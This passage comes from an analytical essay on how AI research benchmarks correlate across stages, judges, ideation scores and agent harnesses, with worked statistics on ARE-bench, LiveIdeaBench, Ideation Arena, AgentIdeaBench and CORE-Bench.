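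With only seven models, a single one can change the result. The correlation between code and writing is 0.65, but it falls to 0.24 without GPT-6.1-Sol and rises to 0.90 without Kimi-K3. Removing GPT-6.1-Sol has such a large effect because it has the highest score on both stages by a wide margin. Its lead may partly reflect its harness, since it ran in Codex and the other six models ran in Claude Code. The intervals also treat the seven models as independent, although two belong to the same Qwen family.

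GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 fully completed 66% and 57% of the tasks, and the other five models completed between 26% and 40%. The two leaders may raise the correlations as models D and E did in the five-model example. Without them, the average correlation between stages falls from 0.75 to 0.63, though all 21 correlations are still positive. Code's average correlation with the other stages falls the most, from 0.73 to 0.41, and its correlation with writing falls to 0.04. The five models rank in the same order on survey and design, and scores on those two stages correlate at more than 0.99.

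Other benchmarks show similar effects. In *OmniVCBench* (2026), which tests scientific reasoning about cells, scores on multiple-choice and open-ended questions correlated at 0.94 across 11 models but at only 0.21 among the four proprietary ones. Four models are too few for the 0.21 to mean much.

*BenchScope* (2026) has a much larger sample. Across 4,576 models, scores on a mathematics test and a test of multi-step reasoning had a rank correlation of about 0.5. In a selected group of 188 models, it was -0.64, with an interval from -0.71 to -0.54. That negative correlation is unlikely to be chance, so the choice of models can reverse a correlation's sign.

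### Shared tasks and a shared judge

Each ARE-bench task contributes to about three stages on average, so the stages aren't separate tests, and anything unusual in how a model handles one task can affect several stage scores. For example, a model that knows little about a project's subject may choose the wrong baseline, write code that departs from the method and misreport the results. That one gap in knowledge would lower its scores for design, code and writing. The effect is larger if several tasks come from the same project.

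Every stage also depends on keeping track of the project. When Lin and colleagues counted only the items about the requested files and general professional standards, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi-K3 each completed about 69% of the tasks. When they added the items that depended on earlier decisions and the project's own materials, the three models completed 40%, 32% and 28%. The ability to find and follow such constraints could contribute to all seven stage scores, like the shared elements in Thomson's dice experiment. The resulting correlations would be real, but they might not appear in a benchmark whose tasks have no project history.

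The judge is another influence shared by all the stages, because one model, GLM-5.3, made nearly all the decisions. If it is lenient towards the way a particular model presents its work, that model's scores rise at every stage and the stages look more alike. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that adding items can't remove this kind of error, because every new item goes to the same judge, so reducing it requires more judges.

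Lin and colleagues checked part of the benchmark with two other judges, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model. The two judges agreed with each other on 93% of 9,874 decisions, and the rankings of the seven models were similar whichever judge scored them, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 on 20 tasks. In 648 of the 715 disagreements, the DeepSeek judge failed an item that the Qwen judge passed. Because a stage passes only if every item does, disagreement on 7% of items can affect far more than 7% of tasks. If the disagreements fell at random, nearly half of the writing tasks, which average nearly nine writing items each, would contain at least one. So would about one in six data and environment tasks, which average only about two items. The check covered overall rankings but not individual stages, and Lin and colleagues say that a comparison with human annotators is still to come.

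Judges can also make the parts of a score look alike through a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises the marks for every part. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested 12 AI judges on student essays and found that marking each criterion in a separate call, instead of all of them in one, halved the effect. ARE-bench uses a separate call for every item, so its halo effect should be smaller than if one call had marked the whole delivery. The separate calls don't remove it entirely, since the judge sees work from the same model each time and may react to the same style.

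Good essays tend to be good in several ways, so high correlations between marks don't prove that there is a halo. Sunkavalli therefore estimated the effect from what remained after a statistical model had accounted for each essay's quality. His first comparison suggested that AI judges had at least as much halo as trained human markers, but a check on matching material found no credible evidence that they had more. A similar analysis of ARE-bench would need every judge's decision on every item, and it would have to separate the judge's impression of a model from the model's real ability.

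### Reading the table with both kinds of error

Noise and the small number of tasks per stage lower the correlations, while shared tasks, the shared judge and the two very strong models raise them. The sizes of these effects are mostly unknown, so the average correlation of 0.75 could be too low or too high as an estimate of how closely the underlying skills are related.

Even so, GPT-6.1-Sol comes first or second at every stage, so someone choosing among these seven models for work like the tasks in ARE-bench would lose little by looking only at the overall score. Survey scores correlate so closely with design scores, and execution scores with analysis scores, that scoring the stages in each pair separately adds very little information about these models. This would hold even if the true correlations were around 0.8, the bottom of their intervals, unless shared tasks or the judge account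 for much of the agreement.

The table is much less informative about the models in the middle. The overall score puts Kimi-K3 behind Qwen3.8-Max, but Kimi-K3 scores six points higher on code and 20 points lower on writing. Given the noise between runs, the code gap could easily be due to chance, but the writing gap probably isn't. A researcher who wants help with a paper therefore has a reason to look at the writing score, however strongly code and writing scores correlate in a larger sample.

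So Lin and colleagues' claim that one score can't capture the profile is right about particular models, but it doesn't show that the stages measure different abilities. Nor does the first component's 80% of the variance show that there is only one ability.

The most important gap is that the tasks don't test ideation, since they start after the researcher has chosen what to study. A model could do well on the survey and design items by reading the literature carefully and planning a sound experiment, without having a good research idea of its own.

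## Benchmarks of idea generation: does ideation follow general capability?

Unlike ARE-bench, three other benchmarks ask models for the research idea itself, and their results seem to conflict. On LiveIdeaBench, idea scores were only weakly related to general ability. On Ideation Arena, the ratings for novelty, feasibility and three other qualities were almost interchangeable, which the researchers attributed to one general reasoning ability. On AgentIdeaBench, originality and impact rose with capability but feasibility did not.

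### Three ways to score an idea

LiveIdeaBench draws on the psychologist J. P. Guilford's distinction, in his work on human creativity, between convergent thinking, which finds the best answer to a well-defined problem, and divergent thinking, which produces many different answers to an open question. Most AI benchmarks test only convergent thinking. To test divergent thinking, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs' Divergent Thinking Capabilities for Scientific Idea Generation with Minimal Context*, gave 41 models one scientific keyword at a time, such as "meiosis", and asked for an idea of at most 100 words. They used 1,180 keywords from 22 fields. (The first author, Kai Ruan, is not the Ruan who developed observational scaling laws.)

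Three judges, drawn at random from a panel of ten strong models, scored each idea from 1 to 10 for originality, feasibility and clarity. The benchmark also scores fluency, which measures how much a model's ideas for the same keyword differ from one another, and flexibility, which is the 30th percentile of the model's scores across keywords. Flexibility therefore rewards models that do well on nearly every keyword. The average of all five scores correlated at 0.357 with scores on LiveBench, a general benchmark that includes reasoning, coding and mathematics.

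Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Ideation Arena*, used human experts as judges instead. For each of 2,191 computer science papers, they gave AI systems the titles and abstracts of the papers it cites, with no access to search, and asked for a full proposal for a new method. A researcher who knew the area then compared two proposals without knowing which systems had written them. The researcher picked the better one on novelty, feasibility, significance, specificity and overall quality, or called it a tie.

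In total, 105 researchers made more than 6,000 comparisons of 14 language models and 10 agents. The agents were five published research workflows, each running on both GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3.2. Chen and colleagues converted the choices into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that system i beats system j is

σ(sᵢ − sⱼ)

Here s is a system's strength and σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. Rescaling the strengths gives Elo ratings like those used in chess. Across the 24 systems, the ratings on the five dimensions correlated with one another at more than 0.95.

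*AGENTIDEABENCH* (Mo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models write a hypothesis of 80 to 150 words in a narrow research area. Each model is tested once with a fixed reading list and once with only the name of the area and a literature search tool, which it can use up to ten times. The paper reports scores under both conditions for 33 models, on 40 areas across computer science, physics, biology, chemistry and medicine. Three judge models score each hypothesis from 1 to 10 for originality, impact, feasibility, clarity and specificity. The software first searches for earlier papers on the same idea, and the judges must base their originality scores on those papers. In the total, originality has a weight of 2, impact 1.5, feasibility 1, and clarity and specificity 0.5 each.

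The benchmarks give conflicting results even on whether original ideas tend to be feasible. The correlations in the last column are new calculations from the published scores, and they compare models, not individual ideas. For AgentIdeaBench, they use the scores with search.

| Benchmark | Systems | What the system writes | Judges | Originality with feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveIdeaBench | 41 | About 100 words | AI models | -0.11 |
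| AgentIdeaBench | 33 | 80 to 150 words | AI models with search results | 0.01 |
| Ideation Arena | 24 | A full proposal | Researchers comparing pairs | 0.95 |

### Why LiveIdeaBench scores barely followed general ability

The correlation of 0.357 has a 95% interval from 0.022 to 0.621, so the data are consistent with anything from almost no relationship to a fairly strong one. The paper reports 41 models, but its interval and p-value match a sample of about 34.

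The way the models were selected probably lowered the correlation as well. Kai Ruan and colleagues took the 41 models with the best LiveBench scores, which narrows the range of general ability. Suppose that the correlation across all models is r, and that the selected group has only a fraction u of the full spread in general ability. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, the correlation within the group is

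ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

If r is 0.6 and the spread is halved, this gives 0.35, almost exactly the published figure. The spread may have shrunk by less than half, because the 41 models included some weak ones, such as a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

A third reason is the make-up of the score. The paper illustrates the gap between ideation and general ability with QwQ-32B-preview, which scored low on LiveBench but well on ideas, and o3-mini-high, which did the opposite. Their ranks on the separate dimensions look quite different.

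| Model | Overall rank of 41 | Originality rank | Fluency rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-preview | 8 | 32 | 2 |
| o3-mini-high | 35 | 9 | 40 |

QwQ-32B-preview's ideas were among the least original but varied a lot. The ideas from o3-mini-high were more original than most but often similar to each other. Fluency affects the ranking more than the other ratings do because it varies more between models, from 4.5 to 7.8, while originality, feasibility and clarity each differ by less than two points between models. Fluency also counts twice, since flexibility is calculated from scores that include it.

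Fluency is a reasonable part of divergent thinking and useful for brainstorming, but a researcher who needs one good idea loses nothing if the model would suggest the same idea again. The paper reports the correlation with LiveBench only for the overall score, so originality alone may correlate more strongly or more weakly with general ability.

Random noise is an unlikely explanation, because the 95% intervals on the overall scores are about 0.04 points either way, with more than a thousand keywords per model. Consistent preferences among the judge models are a bigger concern. Kai Ruan and colleagues warn that AI judges tend to be agreeable, which inflates scores and squeezes them together, and that they may misjudge ideas outside their knowledge.

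### Impressions that spill over between ratings

Chen and colleagues attribute the correlations above 0.95 to a "general reasoning capability". The correlations show that experts who preferred one system's proposals on novelty also preferred them on feasibility, significance and specificity. But Chen and colleagues don't compare their ratings with any outside benchmark, so the result can't show that ideation follows general capability.

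One possible reason is a halo effect like the one Sunkavalli measured in essay marking. The same expert answers all five questions about a pair of proposals, including one about overall quality. An expert who is impressed by a proposal may favour it on every question. With around 500 comparisons per system, one expert's odd choices mostly average out, so the halo effect would matter only if experts shared the same impressions, for instance because they all liked detailed proposals.

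A simple calculation shows how strong it would have to be. Suppose that each novelty rating is a system's true novelty plus k times a general impression, and that each feasibility rating is its true feasibility plus k times the same impression. If the three are unrelated and vary equally, the two ratings correlate at

k² / (1 + k²)

To reach 0.95, k has to be about 4.4, so the impression would count more than four times as much as the quality the expert was asked about. Even if true novelty and feasibility correlated at 0.8, k would have to be 1.7. So either the two qualities are closely linked across these systems, or the experts were mostly judging something else. Chen and colleagues did not test for spillover, which could be tested by asking each expert only one of the five questions.

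The wide spread in the systems' ratings also raises the correlation. On the standard Elo scale, the top system would beat the bottom one about 97% of the time. The seven systems ranked fifth to eleventh are much closer together, and among them novelty and feasibility correlate at only 0.05. Noise accounts for part of that drop, because it moves each rating by roughly 15 points and these seven systems typically differ by only 20 to 25 on each dimension.

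Experts might also simply prefer longer proposals. Chen and colleagues first looked at comparisons between systems whose ratings were within 100 points of each other. The longer proposal won between 52.8% of the time, on novelty, and 58.7% of the time, on specificity. They then added length to the model:

σ(sᵢ − sⱼ + β(log Lᵢ − log Lⱼ))

L is the number of characters in a proposal, and β measures how much length helps. The rank correlations between the original and length-adjusted rankings were 0.75 for specificity, 0.85 for novelty and 0.88 for significance. Length has a modest effect on any single comparison, but some systems consistently write more than others, so the adjustment noticeably changes their rankings.

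The adjustment may also remove real quality, because a proposal with a worked-out method takes more space. In the examples that Chen and colleagues examined, the best systems supplied formulas, algorithms and experimental plans, while the worst wrote something closer to an abstract. The paper doesn't report whether the five dimensions still correlate above 0.95 after the adjustment.

The completeness of proposals could explain much of the difference between the benchmarks. A complete proposal may look more novel because it spells out the new method, and more feasible because it includes an experimental plan. LiveIdeaBench and AgentIdeaBench limit every idea to a short paragraph, so models can gain less on both scores by writing more. LiveIdeaBench's judges gave all three scores in a single answer, which should encourage a halo effect, yet originality and feasibility did not correlate.

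The agents' ratings are also a problem for the idea of one general reasoning ability. DeepSeek V3.2 had an overall rating of 1,100 on its own and between 821 and 1,277 inside the five workflows, where only AI-Researcher improved on the model alone. The workflows ranked in the same order on GPT-4o, which would happen by chance only once in 120 times. Much of the variation between these ten agents therefore comes from the workflow, even though Chen and colleagues had switched off the agents' search tools.

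### When "feasible" means obvious

On AgentIdeaBench, originality and impact correlate at 0.99 across the 33 models, partly because the scoring instructions limit the impact score of any hypothesis that restates a known mechanism. Feasibility has no such link to originality. The highest feasibility score, 6.87, went to Llama-4 Maverick, which scored 2.63 on originality. A hypothesis that repeats what a field already does is easy to carry out, so a model can score well on feasibility without proposing anything new.

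The correlation between originality and feasibility is only 0.01, but feasibility is lowest among models of middling originality. The 11 least original models average 6.09 for feasibility, the middle 11 average 5.80 and the 11 most original average 6.20. Weak models may score well on feasibility because their ideas are safe, and strong ones because they specify workable methods and data. The models in between may try something newer without working out how to do it.

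Mo and colleagues also scored 30 OpenAI and Anthropic models that they left out of their main results. The 13 best of all 63 models average 6.72 for feasibility, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both score 7.00, higher than Llama-4 Maverick. Originality and feasibility correlate at 0.26 across all 63. The finding that feasibility doesn't rise with capability therefore holds for the 33 models in the main table but looks weaker once the strongest models are included.

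Judges also agree least about feasibility. In a check of LiveIdeaBench, six mathematicians rated 22 ideas about partial differential equations. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their average ratings had a reliability of 0.82 for originality, 0.78 for clarity and 0.45 for feasibility. On Ideation Arena, experts agreed slightly less on feasibility than on any other dimension. When Chen and colleagues had 14 language models judge the same pairs of ideas, the models matched the experts on feasibility 55% to 65% of the time, against 52% for random guessing.

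Feasibility also means different things on different benchmarks. Ideation Arena compares proposals on how realistic their experimental designs are, given the hardware and data available. LiveIdeaBench's judges rate "technical implementation and practicality" from a paragraph that may not mention an experiment. A low correlation between feasibility and originality on one benchmark therefore doesn't contradict a high one on another.

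### Search helps good models more, up to a point

AgentIdeaBench tests models with and without search. For the 28 mostly open-weight models in the main analysis, search raised feasibility by 1.21 points, clarity by 0.63, specificity by 0.58 and impact by 0.23. Originality fell by 0.14, which was not statistically significant. With the benchmark's weights, these changes raise the total by 0.34, of which feasibility accounts for 0.22. So at least feasibility and originality can change separately.

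The benefit came from doing the search. When Mo and colleagues gave models a ready-made list of the papers the models' own searches had found, scores were barely higher than with the standard reading list.

Models that scored higher on the fixed reading list gained more from search. The correlation between the fixed-list score and the gain was 0.69 across the 28 models. The weakest quarter lost 0.18 points on average, while the strongest quarter gained 0.76. Noise is unlikely to explain the correlation. The gain is the search score minus the fixed-list score, so an error that raises the fixed-list score lowers the gain and weakens the measured correlation. When Mo and colleagues measured the fixed-list score and the gain on separate halves of the research areas, the correlation still averaged 0.70.

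But the correlation shrinks as stronger models join the sample.

| Models included | Number | Correlation between fixed-list score and gain |
|---|---|---|
| Main group | 28 | 0.69 |
| Plus five Gemini models | 33 | 0.57 |
| Plus 25 OpenAI and Anthropic models | 58 | 0.31 |
| Plus five 2026 frontier models | 63 | 0.18 |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same with search (6.88) as with the reading list (6.90). The model may have already learned what a search would find, or its score may be close to the highest the benchmark gives in practice, since seven award-winning papers, rewritten in the benchmark's format, averaged only 7.71. Mo and colleagues say they lack the evidence to tell these explanations apart.

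Scores with a reading list also bunch together at the top of the main group. The eight models that did best with the list scored within 0.39 points of one another, but their scores with search spanned 1.39 points. In the stronger half of the group, only 12% of pairs of models differed by more than twice the standard error with the reading list, compared with 62% with search. Among strong models, noise alone can therefore make scores on an easy ideation test look unrelated to general ability.

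The 0.69 relates one idea score to the change in another, so it doesn't show whether ideation follows general capability. The closest evidence in the paper is the effect of model size and recency. Among the 22 models with known size and training cutoff, newer models scored higher for their size (correlation 0.74), and larger models scored higher for their age (correlation 0.64). Mo and colleagues conclude that ideation ability has more than one underlying factor, but the effects of size and recency on one score don't show that ideation involves more than one ability.

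Larger and newer models do better at nearly everything, so idea scores seem to rise with general progress across a wide range of models. It is harder to tell whether the scores also distinguish models of the same generation, and only one of the three benchmarks, LiveIdeaBench, compares its scores with an outside test.

### Do idea scores measure ideas?

These correlations depend on whether the judges can recognise a good idea. To check this, researchers usually compare individual ideas, not models, but the correlation among one model's ideas can have the opposite sign to the correlation across models. For example, model A's three ideas might score 2, 3 and 4 for novelty and 4, 3 and 2 for feasibility. Model B's might score 4, 5 and 6 for novelty and 6, 5 and 4 for feasibility, and model C's 6, 7 and 8 for novelty and 8, 7 and 6 for feasibility. Within each model, the correlation is -1, because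 each extra point of novelty comes with one less point of feasibility. But the models average 3, 5 and 7 on both measures, so the correlation across models is 1. Only the correlation across models bears directly on whether research skill is one ability.

*HINDSIGHT* (Jiang, 2026) checked individual ideas against later research. The language model Llama-3.3-70B generated 200 ideas on ten AI topics, 100 after searching papers published before June 2023 and 100 without any search. The study then measured how similar each idea was to 27,589 papers published between June 2023 and December 2025. If an idea was similar enough to at least one paper, it received the score of its best match, based on the paper's citations and whether a leading conference had accepted it. Otherwise it scored zero.

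Another language model also rated the ideas. Among the 100 ideas produced with search, its novelty ratings had a rank correlation of -0.29 with the matching score, so ideas rated more novel were less likely to resemble later influential work. Feasibility ratings had a correlation of 0.25. Without search, the correlation for novelty was -0.14, which was not statistically significant. The model gave the two sets of ideas almost the same overall rating, 7.44 and 7.40, although 81% of the ideas produced with search matched a later paper, compared with 42% of those produced without it.

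Jiang concludes that AI judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. However, an idea that nobody else pursued scores zero however good it is, which puts truly novel ideas at a disadvantage, a bias towards conformity that he acknowledges. A more serious problem is that Llama-3.3-70B's training data run to December 2023, six months into the period that counts as the future, so the model may have repeated papers it had already seen. One of his successful examples matched IP-Adapter, a method for controlling image generators that came out in August 2023. An idea remembered from a published paper would match that paper closely and might look less novel to a judge that also knew it, which would produce a negative correlation even if the judge rated novelty well.

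Ideation Arena allows a similar check with human experts, because each task starts from the references of a real paper. Across the 24 systems, the similarity of proposals to that paper was almost unrelated to the overall rating (rank correlation -0.04) and the novelty rating (-0.08). But the similarity measure was crude, since an average proposal was about as similar to the real paper (0.935) as to another system's proposal for the same task (0.933).

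Mo and colleagues tested their judges on landmark papers rewritten as hypotheses. An early version of the scoring gave these papers 4.78 on average, below the 5.20 average for the models' own ideas. The famous ideas were in the judge models' training data, so the judges marked them down as unoriginal, while fluent new combinations with no obvious precedent scored well. The final version therefore has judges search for earlier work. With that version, award-winning papers in computer science scored 1.50 points above the best model's ideas, but in biology the gap was only 0.28. The improvement is partly by design, because Mo and colleagues used such papers to guide seven rounds of revisions to the scoring.

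They also compared the judges with people on 100 pairs of computer science ideas. The judges agreed with the majority of human raters on 77% of all pairs and on 96% of the 27 pairs with a large difference in score. So for machine learning, such scores can probably separate good ideas from clearly worse ones. They are less dependable for ranking models with ideas of similar quality, and Mo and colleagues describe originality as the dimension that human judgments support least.

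The most direct way to test an idea is to carry it out. In *MLRC-Bench* (2025), agents propose and implement methods for machine learning research problems. A model judge's ratings of the solutions' novelty had a correlation of about -0.06 with how well the solutions worked. This could mean that the ratings were inaccurate, that new methods work no better than familiar ones, or that the agents implemented their better ideas badly.

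## Implementation and reproduction benchmarks: the model, the harness and the skill

Implementation should be easier to score than ideation, because running the code shows whether it works. But a language model can't install software or run an experiment without a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and a working loop, so a benchmark scores the two together. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) defines a research agent as a model plus a scaffold, the procedure it uses to search for a solution. A harness then runs the agent. Other researchers often use "scaffold" to mean both the procedure and the harness.

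### Three research benchmarks and twelve configurations

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks. They tested three of the models at two reasoning settings, which control how long a model thinks before it acts, for a total of 12 configurations. The models are old now, but few other datasets cover so many research tasks.

Three of the benchmarks test research implementation. In CORE-Bench Hard, the agent gets the code and data from a published paper and has to install the software, run the code and answer questions about the results. In SciCode, it writes algorithms that solve problems in natural science, and in ScienceAgentBench, it analyzes data and makes charts based on published studies. Three others serve as a comparison: SWE-bench Verified Mini (50 real software problems), USACO (competitive programming) and GAIA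 (questions that require web search and other tools). The table gives the percentage of tasks solved with a harness suited to each benchmark.

| Model and setting | CORE-Bench Hard | SciCode | ScienceAgentBench | SWE-bench Mini | USACO | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1 | 7.7 | 27.4 | 54.0 | 48.2 | 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, high | 42.2 | 6.9 | 26.5 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 25.4 |
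| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 3.1 | 22.6 | 50.0 | 29.3 | 37.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 33.3 | 1.5 | 24.5 | 44.0 | 45.0 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5, medium | 26.7 | 6.2 | 30.4 | 46.0 | 69.7 | 62.8 |
| o4-mini, high | 26.7 | 4.6 | 27.4 | 50.0 | 58.0 | 55.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high | 24.4 | 4.6 | 30.4 | 54.0 | 26.7 | 35.8 |
| o3, medium | 24.4 | 9.2 | 33.3 | 46.0 | 46.2 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 17.8 | 0.0 | 15.7 | 24.0 | 39.1 | 28.5 |
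| o4-mini, low | 17.8 | 4.6 | 27.4 | 54.0 | 30.9 | 47.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.1 | 1.5 | 12.8 | 24.0 | 27.0 | 19.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 23.5 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 24.9 |

The rank correlations below are new calculations from these scores.

| | SciCode | ScienceAgentBench | SWE-bench Mini | USACO | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| SciCode | | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
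| ScienceAgentBench | | | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

All the correlations are positive, but most are well below the median of 0.73 in Epoch's collection. The average correlation is 0.53 among the three research benchmarks and 0.47 between them and the other three. If implementing research were a separate skill, the gap should be wider. CORE-Bench Hard correlates more closely with fixing software bugs than with either of the other research benchmarks.

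Twelve configurations are too few to support much more than this. The 95% interval is roughly -0.4 to 0.7 for the correlation of 0.24 and 0.4 to 0.9 for the correlation of 0.78. The real uncertainty is larger, because two settings of one model aren't independent cases. Kapoor and colleagues could also afford only a single run for most evaluations. The SciCode ranking depends entirely on how many of 65 problems each configuration solved, which ranged from none to six.

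The rankings sometimes reverse. GPT-4.1 solved 33.3% of CORE-Bench Hard and GPT-5 solved 26.7%, although GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1 on each of the other five benchmarks. The model o3 came first on SciCode and ScienceAgentBench but tied for seventh on CORE-Bench Hard. These results could mean that reproducing papers is a separate skill, and that GPT-5 is weak at it.

But GPT-4.1 solved 15 of the 45 papers and GPT-5 solved 12, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4.1 also did better when Kapoor and colleagues repeated the test in another harness, solving ten papers to GPT-5's five. Even so, later results suggest that much of GPT-5's weakness came from the harnesses.

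### The same tasks in a different harness

Kapoor and colleagues built a generalist harness that works on many benchmarks and compared it with specialist harnesses. The specialist harness did better for 9 of the 12 configurations on CORE-Bench Hard and for 11 of the 12 on SWE-bench Mini. The size of its advantage varied greatly between models.

| Model and setting | SWE-bench Mini, specialist harness | SWE-bench Mini, generalist harness |
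|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, high | 54 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high | 54 | 24 |
| GPT-5, medium | 46 | 12 |
| o4-mini, high | 50 | 2 |
| o3, medium | 46 | 0 |

Across all 12 configurations, the two sets of SWE-bench Mini scores have a rank correlation of 0.55, even though the tasks are identical. This is lower than the 0.68 correlation between SWE-bench Mini and SciCode, which are different tests. For CORE-Bench Hard, scores from the two harnesses have a correlation of 0.71.

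A harness can produce the pattern that led Epoch to conclude that Claude models specialise in software engineering. With the generalist harness, the four Claude configurations take the top four places on SWE-bench Mini, and an analyst who saw only those scores would probably reach a similar conclusion. With the specialist harness, o4-mini at its low setting ties for first. This doesn't refute Epoch's finding, which rests on many more benchmarks.

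Some of the collapses in score may have nothing to do with skill. Kapoor and colleagues note that when OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, it dropped a parameter that many harnesses relied on. They also warn that if an agent hits a provider's rate limit and fails silently, the benchmark counts the failure as a wrong answer.

### How a harness effect looks like a skill

Suppose that a model's score on a benchmark is its ability, a, plus a term c for how well the model and the harness suit each other. Let the two be unrelated, with variances Vₐ and V_c. Two benchmarks that use the same harness then correlate perfectly, apart from noise. Two benchmarks that use different harnesses correlate at

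Vₐ / (Vₐ + V_c)

If V_c is half of Vₐ, this correlation is 0.67. Suppose three coding benchmarks share one harness and three data analysis benchmarks share another. The correlations are 1 within each group and 0.67 between them, so a factor analysis will find two factors. The analyst will name them coding and data analysis, although the models differ in only one ability.

The design of a leaderboard determines whether anyone can detect this. If a harness appears on only one benchmark, its general effect can't be separated from its effect on that benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) separates the two in a leaderboard analysis by relying on one harness that spans eight benchmarks and another that connects a ninth to them. It also includes a separate term for how well each model suits each harness, but estimates it less precisely because few model-harness pairs recur.

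Running every benchmark in one harness removes the false clusters, but if the harness suits some models better than others, those models gain on every benchmark and c becomes part of the general factor. Six of the seven models in ARE-bench ran in Claude Code, so the correlations of its code and execution stages with its other stages could be too high.

### One model at 51% and 95%

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, returned to CORE-Bench with newer models. They had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20, so they built a corrected set of 39 tasks, CORE-Bench v1.1. They then ran three models in three harnesses each: the developer's own (Claude Code or Codex CLI), the open-source OpenCode, and CORE-Agent, the specialist harness from the 2025 leaderboard.

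| Model | Developer's harness | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.7 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.3 | 82.1 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9 | 84.6 | 51.3 |

GPT-5.4 ranks first in the first two columns and last by 31 points in the third. Some reasoning settings differ, but GPT-5.4 ran at medium in both Codex CLI and CORE-Agent, so the setting does not explain the 44-point gap between those harnesses.

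*MedicalHarness* (2026) uses a standard way of splitting up such a table:

score = μ + α + β + γ + ε

Here μ is the overall average, α is the model's average minus μ, β is the harness's average minus μ, γ is the interaction between model and harness, and ε is variation between runs. In the table above, μ is 84.3. GPT-5.4 averages 7.4 points below that, and CORE-Agent 6.5 points below. If the two effects just added up, GPT-5.4 would score 70.4 in CORE-Agent. It scores 51.3, so the interaction is -19.1.

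Doing this for every cell attributes 20% of the variation to the model, 21% to the harness and 59% to the interaction. With a single run per cell, the interaction includes ε. The split depends heavily on the one very low score, so it describes this table and not agents in general.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from a larger set of benchmarks. Its best and worst models differ by 0.451 in raw score, while its best and worst harnesses differ by only 0.087, about a fifth as much. But its statistical model gives each model and each harness one fixed effect, with no interaction term, and a harness that raises one model's scores and lowers another's can have an average effect near zero. So model choice may well matter more on average, but harness choice can still change how particular models rank on a particular benchmark.

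In the logs, GPT-5.4 read an answer from an image of a figure in 56% of runs in CORE-Agent, compared with 1% in Codex CLI. Agents that abandoned the original code and read an image instead were right only about half the time. Agents in Codex CLI made a targeted fix 82% of the time, while those in CORE-Agent did so 49% of the time and otherwise tended to rewrite the code. Targeted fixes succeeded in 95% of cases and rewrites in 68%, and the gap was similar on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both. How often a model diagnoses a fault in code therefore depends partly on its harness, even though diagnosis seems like a research skill that belongs to the model.

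Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks in each of two harnesses, OpenCode and CORE-Agent, but the harnesses disagreed on 12 tasks, and only one task defeated both. If the seven failures in each harness had fallen on tasks at random, they would have disagreed on 11 or 12. Most of the failures were therefore on tasks the model could solve. Without repeated runs in the same harness, though, we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the harness and how much from luck. Luck could also explain much of Nadgir and colleagues' finding that picking the best harness for each task afterwards would bring Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 to 100%, since picking the best of three attempts that differed only by luck could do nearly as well.

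GPT-5 solved 26.7% of the original CORE-Bench Hard in CORE-Agent and 84.6% of the corrected tasks in Codex CLI. The corrections explain some of the rise, but GPT-5 plainly could reproduce papers, which the 2025 leaderboard didn't show. Nadgir and colleagues didn't test GPT-4.1, so nobody knows whether the reversal would have held.

### What saturation does to correlations

CORE-Bench accuracy no longer separates the best agents. On the 39 tasks of v1.1, Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent scored 100%, and several agents in Codex CLI scored 97.4%, missing one task. If an agent could solve 95% of such tasks on average, its score would have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points across sets of 39 tasks. GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI scored between 92.3% and 97.4% across eight settings, a spread no larger than chance would produce.

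Noise then dominates the correlations, as data from Nadgir and colleagues clearly show. They built another 19 tasks that test the same skill, mostly in engineering and physics, and ran the same 12 Codex CLI agents on both sets. The rank correlation between the two sets, calculated from the published scores, is 0.07.

The lack of correlation between the two sets probably arises because both are too easy for these agents, most of which are the same model at different settings. It is less likely to mean that reproducing papers in medicine and social science is unrelated to reproducing them in physics. On the smaller set, a single task is worth 5.3 points. In a score matrix of current models, CORE-Bench accuracy would be unrelated to the other columns, and a component analysis might well give it its own component. SciCode had the opposite problem in 2025, when its tasks were too hard and the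 best score was 9.2%.

Nadgir and colleagues argue against retiring a saturated benchmark, because agents with the same accuracy still differ in other ways. GPT-5.3-Codex matched the 97.4% accuracy of GPT-5.4 at its high setting and cost about 60% less. Cost per solved task could therefore still rank models by implementation skill, although it also depends on what developers charge.

### Interpretability research and a four-model correlation

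SAEScientist-Bench is much harder and tests work closer to analysis. Agents study another language model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits the model's internal activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. For each of 20 concepts, such as text written in Portuguese, the agent must find the best matching feature among 131,072. It writes test sentences, sees which features respond, compares candidates and submits one.

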